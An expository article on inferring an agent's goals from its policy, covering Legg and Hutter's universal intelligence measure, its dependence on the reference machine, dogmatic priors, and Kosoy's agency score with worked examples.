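# Measuring how agentic a system is, and using the measure to infer its utility function

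## Policies, utility functions and the question of what an agent wants

Goal inference is the attempt to determine whether a system, such as an animal, a person or a computer program, pursues a goal and, if so, which one. The observer knows what the system does in each situation it might meet, but nothing about its inner workings.

Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers what an agent wants by searching for rewards that would make its observed behaviour a sensible choice. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, proposed scoring a system against simple goals. For each goal, the score is higher the fewer randomly drawn rules of behaviour do as well as the system does, and the goals with high scores are taken as the system's own. Both approaches borrow their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of how systems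 learn to act from rewards. Kosoy's also needs a measure of how simple a goal is, which comes from the theory of computation.

### Why the question arises

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes a way of predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional stance. One assumes that a system is rational, ascribes beliefs and desires to it, and expects it to do whatever would best serve those desires if the beliefs were true. For example, if a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will go by supposing that it has noticed both and wants to eat and stay alive. They don't need to have studied mazes or the mouse's training. Dennett considers taking the stance a pragmatic choice, neither right nor wrong in itself. It is useful when predicting from the system's design or physics is impracticable, as it is for the opponent of a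 good chess program.

A chess player need not care whether the program really wants to win, but someone who has to judge an unfamiliar machine may need a firmer answer. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy asks for a theory that would identify which systems are agents, and of what kind, without assuming their goals in advance. Such a theory could be used to study agents that nobody set out to build, such as those that evolution produced and those that AI training might produce. It would also have to leave some systems without a utility function, since, as Kosoy remarks, there is no canonical way to ascribe one to a rock.

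She would also use it to serve people whose wishes nobody has written down. In this scheme, which she calls superimitation, an AI system receives a person's way of behaving and then pursues the same goals much better. Copying the behavior would not be enough, because a perfect copy of a mediocre chess player plays mediocre chess. To play well on that person's behalf, a program has to work out that the person was trying to win and which moves were mistakes.

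### Actions, histories and policies

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the standard set-up with a game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show. A right guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment.

An *action* is something the agent can do at a given step, such as guessing 1. An *observation* is what the environment sends back, such as two heads. A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far: guessed 1, saw 2, guessed 1, saw 1. A *policy* is a rule giving an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every possible history, such as "always guess 1". An *environment* is a rule giving the probability of each next observation after every history. With two fair coins,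 the probabilities are 1/4 for no heads, 1/2 for one head and 1/4 for two heads, whatever the agent guesses.

A policy covers histories that never occur, so it contains much more than a record of behaviour. For example, one player might always guess 1, while another guesses 1 unless two heads have come up ten times in a row, and then switches to 2. The two may act identically for a whole evening despite following different policies. Anyone who infers goals from a policy therefore assumes much more knowledge than someone watching the agent would have.

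A *reward function* assigns a number to each step of a history, such as 1 if the guess was right and 0 if it was wrong. Legg and Hutter have the environment send the reward to the agent alongside the observation, because they want to set the agent a task. An observer trying to infer the mouse's goal sees no such reward, so the observer has to propose a reward function as a function of the history.

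A *utility function* assigns a number to each complete, infinite history. The usual choice is a sum of rewards with *discounting*, which multiplies a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. In Legg and Hutter's example, with γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 now if it lies ten steps ahead and about 0.004 if it lies a hundred steps ahead. An agent that cares only whether it ever guesses right, no matter when, has a utility function that no discounted sum of bounded rewards can reproduce, because a first success in the distant future would have to count as much as one today.

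The choice of the discount factor γ can reverse the ranking of two policies. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while a second explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first has 90 points and the second 36, and the second catches up only at cycle 640. On a scale where a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, discounting with γ = 0.95 values the first policy at 0.9 and the second at about 0.21. With γ = 0.999 the second policy is worth more, at about 0.94. An observer who knows what an agent finds rewarding therefore still has to learn how much it discounts future reward.

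### Priors and expected utility

An agent usually doesn't know which environment it is in. A *prior* is a probability distribution over environments. For example, it might assign probability 1/2 to a pair of fair coins and 1/2 to a pair that always lands heads. The *expected utility* of a policy is the average utility of the histories it might lead to, weighted by their probability under the prior. If only the first round mattered, guessing 1 would have an expected utility of 1/4 under this prior, because it can win only if the coins are fair, and then only half the time. Guessing 2 would have an expected utility of 5/8. The best policy for the whole game is to guess 2 until a tail appears and 1 from then on.

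A bystander who believes the coins are fair would take that player's first guess for a mistake, or for a sign that the player likes the number 2. Behaviour depends on both the utility function and the prior, so an observer's error about one leads to an error about the other. Dennett noticed the same circularity in everyday explanations of behaviour, where we attribute to people the beliefs that would make their behaviour appropriate given their desires, and the desires that would make it appropriate given their beliefs.

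Theorems by von Neumann and Morgenstern and by Savage give a reason for an agent to average utility over outcomes rather than, say, look only at the worst case. They derive expected utility from a few natural assumptions about choice. Kosoy counts these theorems as evidence for expected utility, but gives more weight to the theories that grew up around it, such as control theory and game theory.

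Observing an agent's choices cannot determine its utility function uniquely. If we multiply a utility function U by a positive number a and add any number b, the expected utility of every policy changes from E[U] to a·E[U] + b, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For example, paying the coin player in cents and adding a fixed five dollars changes none of the guesses. A negative a would reverse every preference, and a = 0 would make the agent indifferent between all policies. Goal inference can therefore at best identify a utility function up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, and two answers that differ only in this way are equivalent. With rewards, adding the same constant at every step is harmless when all histories run forever, because the discounted total shifts by a fixed amount. But if the agent can end the game early, adding a positive constant makes a longer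 game more attractive.

### Description length

Rescaling is a mild ambiguity. A worse one is that every policy that never randomises is optimal for some utility function, such as the one that gives 1 to every history in which the agent acts as the policy prescribes and 0 to all others. Inferring a goal from behaviour therefore tells us something only if the inference favours simple goals over complicated ones.

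The standard measure of simplicity is *description length*, also known as Kolmogorov complexity and written K. According to Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin introduced it independently, Solomonoff in 1964 out of an interest in induction, Kolmogorov in 1965 to study information, and Chaitin in 1966 to study randomness. The description length K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed *reference machine* output x. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has a tiny description length because a short loop prints it, while a long irregular string has no program much shorter than itself. Most strings are irregular, because there are few short programs. At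 any given length, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The description length of a utility function is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

The definition depends on the reference machine, but switching from one machine to another changes description lengths by at most a constant. Let A and B be two reference machines. Since B is universal, some program q makes B behave exactly like A. Putting q in front of A's shortest program for x gives a program for x on B. B's description length for x therefore exceeds A's by at most the length of q, which is the same for every x. The same argument with A and B swapped gives a bound in the other direction.

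*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov as expecting the constant to be hundreds of bits for reasonable machines, not tens of thousands. The description length of *War and Peace* would then be almost the same on any of them. But a simple utility function may itself need no more than hundreds of bits, so the choice of machine can decide which of two goals counts as simpler.

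Unreasonable universal machines give far worse results. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes one on which a string of n zeros has a greater description length than any other n-bit string. It also shows how to alter a machine so that a very short program prints any one chosen long string. The same method can give even a made-to-order utility function a short description on some machine.

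In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to eliminate the choice of universal machine by assigning probabilities to the machines themselves. Unnatural machines should be hard to emulate, so he let universal machines emulate one another at random and asked how often each would occur in the long run. He proved that no such long-run distribution exists on the set of all machines, and he took the reason for the failure to suggest that every other attempt must fail too. Restricting the set to some smaller class of machines can remove part of the dependence on this choice.

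A second limitation is that no program computes K. If one did, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. That short program would itself describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Bédard describes an older version, Berry's paradox, about the smallest number that cannot be described in twenty syllables. The phrase that defines this number has only nineteen. The length of any program that outputs x is an upper bound on K(x), so one can approach the true value from above but never know that one has reached it.

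### The simplicity prior

Description length also yields a prior. Legg and Hutter motivate it with the intelligence-test problem of continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2k gives 10 as the next number, while the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Nearly everyone answers 10, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. The *simplicity prior*, or Solomonoff prior, quantifies this principle by giving an environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)). Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight.

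Weights of this kind can serve as probabilities only if they sum to at most 1, which is guaranteed if no program is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, and their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Bédard's general proof matches each program to the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with it. A program of length n covers an interval of width 2⁻ⁿ. The intervals cannot overlap, because no program begins another, so their widths sum to at most 1. The weight of a program is also the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. In the version that *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets out, the prior probability of a string is the sum of these weights over all programs whose output begins with the string. The probability of a particular next bit is the prior probability of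 the string with that bit added, divided by that of the original string.

The prior is attractive because it limits how much worse a predictor using it can do than any single hypothesis. A predictor's loss at each step is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit. The mixture of all hypotheses assigns any sequence a probability of at least hypothesis i's weight times the probability that hypothesis i assigns it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives from this that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most minus the logarithm of hypothesis i's weight. With simplicity weights, the mixture's total loss is therefore at most 500 bits more than that of a 500-bit hypothesis, on any sequence of any length.

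The same chapter shows that no computable predictor can have the guarantee, using an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build an infinite sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, so some program predicts it perfectly, while the predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step. The simplicity prior has the guarantee, so it is uncomputable.

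Legg and Hutter hold that weighting environments by program length essentially solves long-standing problems of inductive inference. Sterkenburg disagrees, arguing that every prior expresses assumptions about the world and that considering only computable environments is one such assumption. For goal inference, a more important problem may be that the prior represents what the observed system treats as likely, and a mouse need not weight possibilities by program length.

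The choice of reference machine also matters more for the prior than for description length. A constant difference in K becomes a constant factor in the weights, so if an environment's K differs by 100 bits between two machines, its probability differs by a factor of about 10³⁰. This can change expected utilities under the simplicity prior, and therefore the ranking of policies.

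## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence and its dependence on the reference machine

An older way of scoring policies is based on the simplicity prior. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers. They condensed these into one idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a formula.

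### The formula and the policy that maximises it

The *universal intelligence* of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the description length of μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ.

The formula has no discount factor, because any fixed factor also fixes how far ahead an agent plans. With γ = 0.95, only about the next 20 steps matter much, and a horizon long enough for tic-tac-toe is too short for chess. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so the environment determines how much early and late rewards count.

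An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each observation. A series of fair coin tosses is computable, although no program can predict the tosses. Legg and Hutter leave out uncomputable environments because nobody could test an agent in them on a computer, and they point out that standard physics contains no law that is uncomputable in this sense.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the simplicity prior. The weights must be unequal because equal positive weights over infinitely many environments would have an infinite sum. Since the weights sum to at most 1 and the total reward in any environment is at most 1, every score lies between 0 and 1.

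An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. An elaborate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does needs a long description, yet every policy succeeds in it. Legg and Hutter chose complexity because they want to credit agents for expecting simple explanations, even when they turn out to be false. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "yes or no?" about each. "Yes" earns the note every time until the 13th round, when the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say "no" and survive, but "yes" was the more intelligent answer. The measure favours agents that say "yes" because games without the shooting have shorter descriptions and therefore more weight.

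*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) questions this use of Occam's razor. Short programs deserve more weight when they are answers, such as explanations of data, but here the programs are questions put to the agent. Longer programs pose harder questions, so one could argue for giving them more weight. Hibbard concedes, however, that with infinitely many environments the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

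Legg and Hutter check the formula on some simple agents. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in only one complicated environment and fails in almost all others. A simple learner scores higher. It records which action brought the most reward after each observation and takes that action, except that one time in ten it acts at random. It still can't exploit an environment that rewards any action different from the previous one, because it ignores its own last action. It also does badly on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward at every step, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives sixteen times the reward for resting. A longer memory would solve the first problem and planning two steps ahead would solve the second, so both changes should raise the score.

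AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the policy with the highest score. At each step, it weights every environment by its prior probability and by how well it accounts for the history so far, then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward over all possible continuations. Υ(π) is the expected utility of π when the utility function is total reward and the prior is the simplicity prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is therefore best on average under this prior, but other agents can beat it in particular environments.

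No program can compute AIXI, because AIXI depends on K. But computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. A policy could follow a table of AIXI's actions for the first thousand or million steps and then do anything, because later rewards hardly count. Such a table exists for every length, although no single program could produce all of them.

### How two machines can rank the same policies differently

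The formula does not specify the reference machine, and the choice of machine can determine which of two policies is more intelligent. Suppose the A-environment rewards only action A, giving 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, for a total of 1. The B-environment rewards action B in the same way. The policies to compare are "always A" and "always B".

Let X and Y be two reference machines built from an ordinary universal machine. On X, the program 0 outputs the A-environment and the program 110 outputs the B-environment. If a program starts with 10, X runs the rest on the ordinary machine. Y is identical except that 0 outputs the B-environment and 110 the A-environment. Both machines are universal because they can run any ordinary program after the prefix 10. All other environments have a total weight of at most 1/4, since their programs all begin with 10.

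| | Machine X | Machine Y |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the A-environment | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Weight of the B-environment | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Score of "always A" | at least 1/2 | at most 3/8 |
| Score of "always B" | at most 3/8 | at least 1/2 |

"Always A" is more intelligent than "always B" on machine X and less intelligent on machine Y, whatever happens in the other environments. Yet the description lengths on the two machines differ only for the A-environment and the B-environment, by two bits each.

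Hibbard constructs a more extreme machine. Its program 1 outputs one chosen environment, and every ordinary program needs, say, eleven extra zeros in front. The chosen environment then has half of the possible weight, and all others together have less than a thousandth. An agent's universal intelligence on this machine is therefore about half its reward in that environment.

### Why the constant matters here

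Switching reference machines changes description lengths by at most a constant. That constant matters little for long objects, but universal intelligence depends mostly on environments with short descriptions, where the constant can be as large as the description length itself. Hibbard notes that all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score comes from finitely many environments, and the simplest weigh the most.

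*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if description lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, an environment's share of the total weight can grow by a factor of up to 4^c. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so even when c is 10, this bound puts almost no limit on how far a ranking can change.

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant, because they only prove theorems that hold for every universal machine. The claim that always taking action A is more intelligent than always taking action B does not hold for every universal machine, and neither do most of the comparisons one would want an intelligence measure to make.

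Predictors have a further advantage over agents. The next observation arrives whatever the predictor expected, so every mistake gives it evidence against a bad prior. On a computable sequence, changing the reference machine therefore changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. But an agent observes only the consequences of the actions it takes. If its prior assigns high probability to disaster after some action, it may never take that action, and so never learn that the prior was wrong.

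### Priors that keep an agent from exploring

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this weakness to make AIXI follow almost any policy. In the two-coin guessing game, for example, the aim would be a prior under which AIXI always guesses 0, even though with fair coins this wins a quarter of the rounds and always guessing 1 wins half.

The construction begins with the ordinary mixture, which weights every computable environment by its simplicity. It then defines a trap environment that behaves exactly like the mixture as long as the agent guesses 0, but permanently stops giving reward after any other guess. The new prior assigns weight 1/2 to the trap and multiplies all the ordinary weights by 1/2000. It is still universal because every computable environment keeps a positive weight.

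The trap starts with 99.9% of the total weight. As long as the agent guesses 0, the trap and the ordinary mixture give the same probability to every observation, so the trap's share stays at 99.9%. On a scale where 1 is the most the agent could still earn, guessing 0 is worth about 1/4 and any other guess is worth less than 1/1000. AIXI therefore guesses 0 for ever, although it can see that one head comes up in half the rounds. It is maximising its expected winnings under a strange prior, but someone watching might conclude that it likes the number 0 or wants to lose.

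Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. They prove that for every computable policy and every threshold, however small, some dogmatic prior makes the agent follow the policy as long as it expects more reward than the threshold from doing so. For example, a dogmatic prior could make an agent predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. A dogmatic prior doesn't constrain an agent that cares only about its next reward, since that agent loses nothing by entering the trap.

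If AIXI uses a suitable dogmatic prior and an evaluator measures its intelligence with the ordinary one, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. The evaluator can also leave AIXI unchanged and alter the measure, putting nearly all the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward. AIXI then scores close to 0, while every policy that begins differently scores close to 1. Conversely, every computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine.

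Another construction gives all policies the same intelligence, provided that the agent cares only about its first m steps. Every program on the machine starts with m extra bits, one for each step. If there are two possible actions, a 1 makes the machine swap the agent's action for the other one before the environment receives it. All combinations of the m bits have the same weight, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward.

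Pareto optimality is a weaker standard that needs no weights. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy does. Any rival that does better somewhere must choose a different action after the same history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the original policy's action is taken and nothing if the rival's is, so the rival does worse there.

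The machine that makes all policies tie is odd, because none of its programs is shorter than the agent's lifetime. But the dogmatic machines can be close to ordinary ones. Leike and Hutter calculate that with a threshold of 1/1000, a dogmatic machine needs only about ten extra bits to run ordinary programs. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, an ordinary machine needs a fixed overhead plus a description of the policy and the threshold, and a policy like "always guess 0" has a very short description.

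Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. The later theorems show that bad machines exist, but not how common they are among the machines people would choose. Their expectation may therefore be right about natural machines, but nobody has been able to say which machines are natural.

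### Equal weights make all agents equal

Hibbard shows that weighting all environments equally, another way to avoid favouring particular ones, gives every agent the same score in a finite version of the measure. That score is the average of the possible rewards. In this version, environments have a fixed number of internal states and never return to an earlier state, and all environments of the same size have the same weight.

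To prove this, he picks a state and an action and groups together environments that differ only in the reward for that action in that state. Because an environment never returns to a state, the agent cannot have seen this reward before, so it behaves identically in all of them until it receives the reward. Each possible reward therefore comes up equally often, whatever the agent does. This is a *no-free-lunch theorem*, a result that all methods do equally well when averaged over all problems. With equal weights, an agent can learn nothing about an environment's future from its past.

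Hibbard thinks his conditions describe the physical world. He cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information, and infers from the second law of thermodynamics that it never returns to exactly the same state.

The theorem doesn't refute universal intelligence, because Legg and Hutter weight environments unequally. They had already made this reply to critics who invoked earlier no-free-lunch theorems. But the theorem implies that their measure can distinguish agents only because it favours some environments over others. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a preference for simplicity is a universal bias that lets one algorithm succeed in all interesting problem domains. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's attempt to relate intelligence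 to decision-making but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Even someone who accepts the razor still has to choose a reference machine, which determines what counts as simple.

### Proposed repairs

Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only small reference machines, with few states and symbols. Justifying this restriction requires a reason to think that small machines are unbiased, and Müller's attempt to derive a natural choice of machine failed. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that a class of natural machines, if there is one, must exclude those that give arbitrary weights to environments, but this condition doesn't identify such a class.

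One could also require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each emulate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that this only shifts the problem to choosing the standard machine. The requirement also has a second weakness, because by their figures a machine that is dogmatic about a very simple policy could meet it.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. This would make different researchers' results comparable. But agreeing on a different machine would change some of the rankings, and the agreement itself is no reason to prefer one ranking to another.

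Hibbard proposes describing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations and setting a minimum and maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few tiny programs from dominating the score, and the maximum leaves a finite number of environments, so the weights no longer have to shrink as programs get longer. He chose numerical operations to make the environments resemble the physical world. However, the measure is no longer universal, because his choice of language and length limits determines which abilities count.

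*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares two agents by an election instead of weighting environments. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, and an ultrafilter specifies which sets of voters are large enough to win. With finitely many voters, the rules that Alexander wants would make one environment a dictator, whose vote always decides the result. With infinitely many voters, rules without a dictator also exist. The method ranks agents but doesn't score them, and nobody can write down a suitable ultrafilter explicitly. The ranking also depends on the choice of ultrafilter, much as Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the choice of reference machine. For example, the agents "always A" and "always B" each win in infinitely many environments, so some ultrafilters favour one and some the other.

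Bennett (2022) makes a more radical proposal in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*. He attributes the dependence on a reference machine to the separation of agent and environment, which allows an agent to reason with one machine while an evaluator scores it with another. His theory makes the agent part of its environment and replaces description length with "weakness", roughly the number of tasks that a set of rules can be used to complete. He claims that this measure is objective and computable, though slow to calculate. His approach would make goal inference harder, because inference starts from a policy, and a policy presupposes a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The count of tasks may also depend on the finite vocabulary used to describe them, much as description length depends on the machine.

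Lattimore keeps the measure unchanged and adds exploration to the agent, producing BayesExp. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero over time in every computable environment, whichever reference machine supplies its prior. This requires trying actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Falling into an inescapable trap can even help an agent meet this standard, because the best achievable value is then only what can be achieved inside the trap.

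For practical tests, Legg and Hutter suggest counting a program's running time as well as its length, which would make complexity computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops an approximation that can be used as a test. Computable weights still depend on the reference machine. Kosoy takes a different approach and claims that her measure of goal-directedness changes by at most an additive constant when the reference machine changes.

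### Reward as an input

Even with a perfect reference machine, universal intelligence would be of little use for finding out what an agent wants, because it measures how well the agent collects rewards that somebody else has defined. Legg and Hutter let the environment supply the reward, much as a trainer gives treats to a dog. They did so because an agent with a built-in goal could pursue only that goal, and because many agents cannot understand spoken instructions.

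The policy that minimises expected reward under the simplicity prior has the lowest possible score, but Leike and Hutter point out that scoring this low is just as hard as scoring very high. Replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns the minimiser into a maximiser. The minimiser plans as well as AIXI and has the opposite goal, yet it scores below an agent that acts at random. Similarly, a mouse that cares only about cheese would do badly in environments that reward something else, however cleverly it searched for cheese.

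Legg and Hutter acknowledge that their framework would be more accurate with a separate goal system, which would interpret the state of the environment and reward the agent accordingly. The universe contains no rewards for particular agents, and people's own bodies produce their pleasure and pain. But an agent with complete control over its reward could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They include the goal system in the environment, which was enough for their purposes.

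*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function on histories and proves that an optimal policy exists. Continuity means roughly that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. An observer can therefore replace reward with a utility function, calculate a policy's expected utility, and repeat this for other candidate goals.

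However, the candidate with the highest expected utility need not be the agent's goal. A utility function that assigns 1 to every history gives every policy, even a rock's, an expected utility of 1. Adding a positive constant to a utility function raises its expected value without changing how it ranks policies. To compare candidate goals, the observer has to know how difficult each one is to achieve.

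## Scoring a policy against random policies

One way to find out how difficult a goal is would be to draw policies at random and see how many of them achieve it as well as the observed system does. Kosoy's measure works in this way. It takes a utility function, a prior and a *baseline distribution*, which is a probability distribution over policies from which the random competitors come. The *agency score* of a policy π is

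score(π) = −log₂ P[ EU(π′) ≥ EU(π) ],

where π′ is a policy drawn from the baseline and EU is expected utility under the prior. If half of all random policies do at least as well as π, its score is 1 bit. If only one in a million does, its score is about 20 bits. The lowest possible score is 0, for a policy that every competitor equals or beats.

### Ten turns

Suppose a walker comes to ten forks in a row and turns left or right at each. The walker observes nothing, so a policy is a list of ten turns, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. The baseline gives each policy the same probability, and the utility is the number of right turns.

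| Right turns | Policies with exactly this many | Policies that do at least as well | Agency score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | 11 | 6.54 |
| 8 | 45 | 56 | 4.19 |
| 7 | 120 | 176 | 2.54 |
| 6 | 210 | 386 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 252 | 638 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,023 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 | 0 |

An observer who doesn't know what the walker wants can repeat the calculation with the opposite utility function, the number of left turns. A walker with nine right turns then scores only about 0.001 bits, because 1,023 of the 1,024 policies turn left at least once. The comparison strongly favours turning right as the goal. For a walker who turns right five times, both utility functions give 0.68 bits, so there is no reason to ascribe either goal.

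The score is also low for utility functions that are easy to satisfy. A constant utility function gives every policy a score of 0, since all competitors tie. The walker who always turns right scores 0.001 bits for the goal "turn right at least once", 1 bit for "turn right at the first fork" and 10 bits for "turn right as often as possible". The formula has to count ties, because if it counted only competitors that do strictly better, the constant function would give every policy an infinite score.

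Rescaling the utility function leaves every score unchanged, because the ranking of policies stays the same. Stretching the scale unevenly can change the ranking. When a reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asked Kosoy whether any strictly increasing transformation would also leave the scores unchanged, she replied that it would change expected values. For example, a policy that gets 5 points for certain has a higher expected value than one that gets 0 or 9 points with equal probability, 5 against 4.5. If we square the points, the second policy has the higher expected value, 40.5 against 25. Each of the walker's policies has a certain outcome, so squaring the number of right turns would make no difference.

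The agency score can detect a goal that a system pursues imperfectly. A walker who turns right at nine forks out of ten scores 6.54 bits, about three and a half fewer than one who turns right at all ten. If we ascribed goals only to systems that pursue them perfectly, this walker would be no better a candidate for liking right turns than one who tossed a coin at every fork. A system can make more mistakes and still score higher if its record is longer. Turning right ninety times out of a hundred scores about 56 bits, and even sixty out of a hundred scores 5.1, higher than eight out of ten does. The score therefore mixes how reliably a system pursues a goal with how many opportunities it had to do so. If two systems had different numbers of opportunities, their scores alone can't show which is more skilled.

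### Yudkowsky's optimization power

The idea of measuring success by its improbability is older than Kosoy's work. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, starts with a mind's preference ordering over outcomes and a way of measuring the space of outcomes, such as counting them. He then takes the proportion of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved and converts it to bits, as in the formula above. Setting a two-way switch to the preferred position scores one bit. Writing a play as good as Shakespeare's scores many more, because it would take far more than a trillion random shuffles of a book's letters to produce one by chance.

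Yudkowsky's main measure scores outcomes, while Kosoy's scores policies by their expected utility. The two can disagree when luck is involved. Suppose a gambler calls twenty tosses of a fair coin correctly. Only about one in a million sequences of calls would have been entirely correct, so the outcome scores 20 bits of optimization power. But before the tosses, every sequence of calls had the same expected number of successes, so all policies tie and the gambler's agency score is 0. Conversely, a player who always guesses one head in the two-coin game may lose every round and still have the highest possible agency score.

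Yudkowsky anticipated this change when he remarked that, given a utility function and a plan's probable consequences, one could ask how improbably high the plan's expected utility is among all possible plans, which is nearly the agency score. Kosoy turned the remark into a formula with an explicit prior and replaced plans with policies, which also determine how an agent reacts to what it observes. She then used the formula to search for an unknown utility function. Yudkowsky had also discussed that problem, in terms of compression. In his view, treating something as a mind is worthwhile only if stating its goals and power shortens the total description of its behavior.

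One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised an objection that applies to both measures by comparing its measure to a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme by chance. Whatever the utility function, a policy drawn from the baseline scores s bits or more with probability at most 2⁻ˢ. But a p-value is not the probability that chance produced the result. The reader imagined a world in which every optimizer achieves at least 100 bits. A score of 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though the probability of scoring that high by chance is at most 1 in 1,024. To conclude from a high score that a system has a goal, one also needs to know how often systems with goals reach such scores.

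Another reader compared a climber who walks up the only hill in a landscape with one who finds the highest of many peaks. If both end up at equally rare heights, they get the same number of bits, though the second seems to have done something harder. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to measure only how rare the result was, and that effort depends on who is searching, since a problem that is hard for one mind may be easy for another. A high agency score is therefore not evidence that a system thought hard.

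### Choosing the baseline

What counts as an achievement depends on the distribution the competitors are drawn from. Yudkowsky observes that people usually compare a machine with humans, so a solution that is obvious to us doesn't impress us, even if a chimpanzee or a snail could never find it. He thinks this is one reason people said AI had made no progress. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several measures that use a default distribution, which represents what one expects to happen with no action or some default action. If the path sloped so that anything moving along it turned right nine times out of ten, ten right turns would have a default probability of 0.35 and be worth only 1.5 bits.

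The baseline in the ten-turn example is *uniform*, meaning that all policies are equally likely. This makes the arithmetic easy, but it gives any regular behaviour a very high score if the behaviour goes on long enough. Always turning right scores 1,000 bits after a thousand forks. On an endless path, with a discounted count of right turns as the utility, its score would be infinite, because the probability of choosing right at every fork by chance is zero. A device that could only point right would score just as well.

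The alternative is a *simplicity-weighted* baseline, which makes policies with short programs more likely, as the simplicity prior does for environments. In a crude version, half the time the baseline picks one of four simple policies with equal probability: always left, always right, alternating starting with left, or alternating starting with right. The rest of the time it picks uniformly from all 1,024 policies. "Always right" then has a probability slightly above 1/8. Ten right turns score 2.99 bits instead of 10, and nine score 2.94 instead of 6.54. Even with a thousand forks instead of ten, "always right" would score no more than 3 bits.

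Any policy does at least as well as itself, so its score can't exceed minus the logarithm of its own probability in the baseline. If the baseline weights policies by simplicity, this limit is roughly the policy's description length. A policy can therefore have a high score only if it is complicated and simpler policies do worse by the utility function in question.

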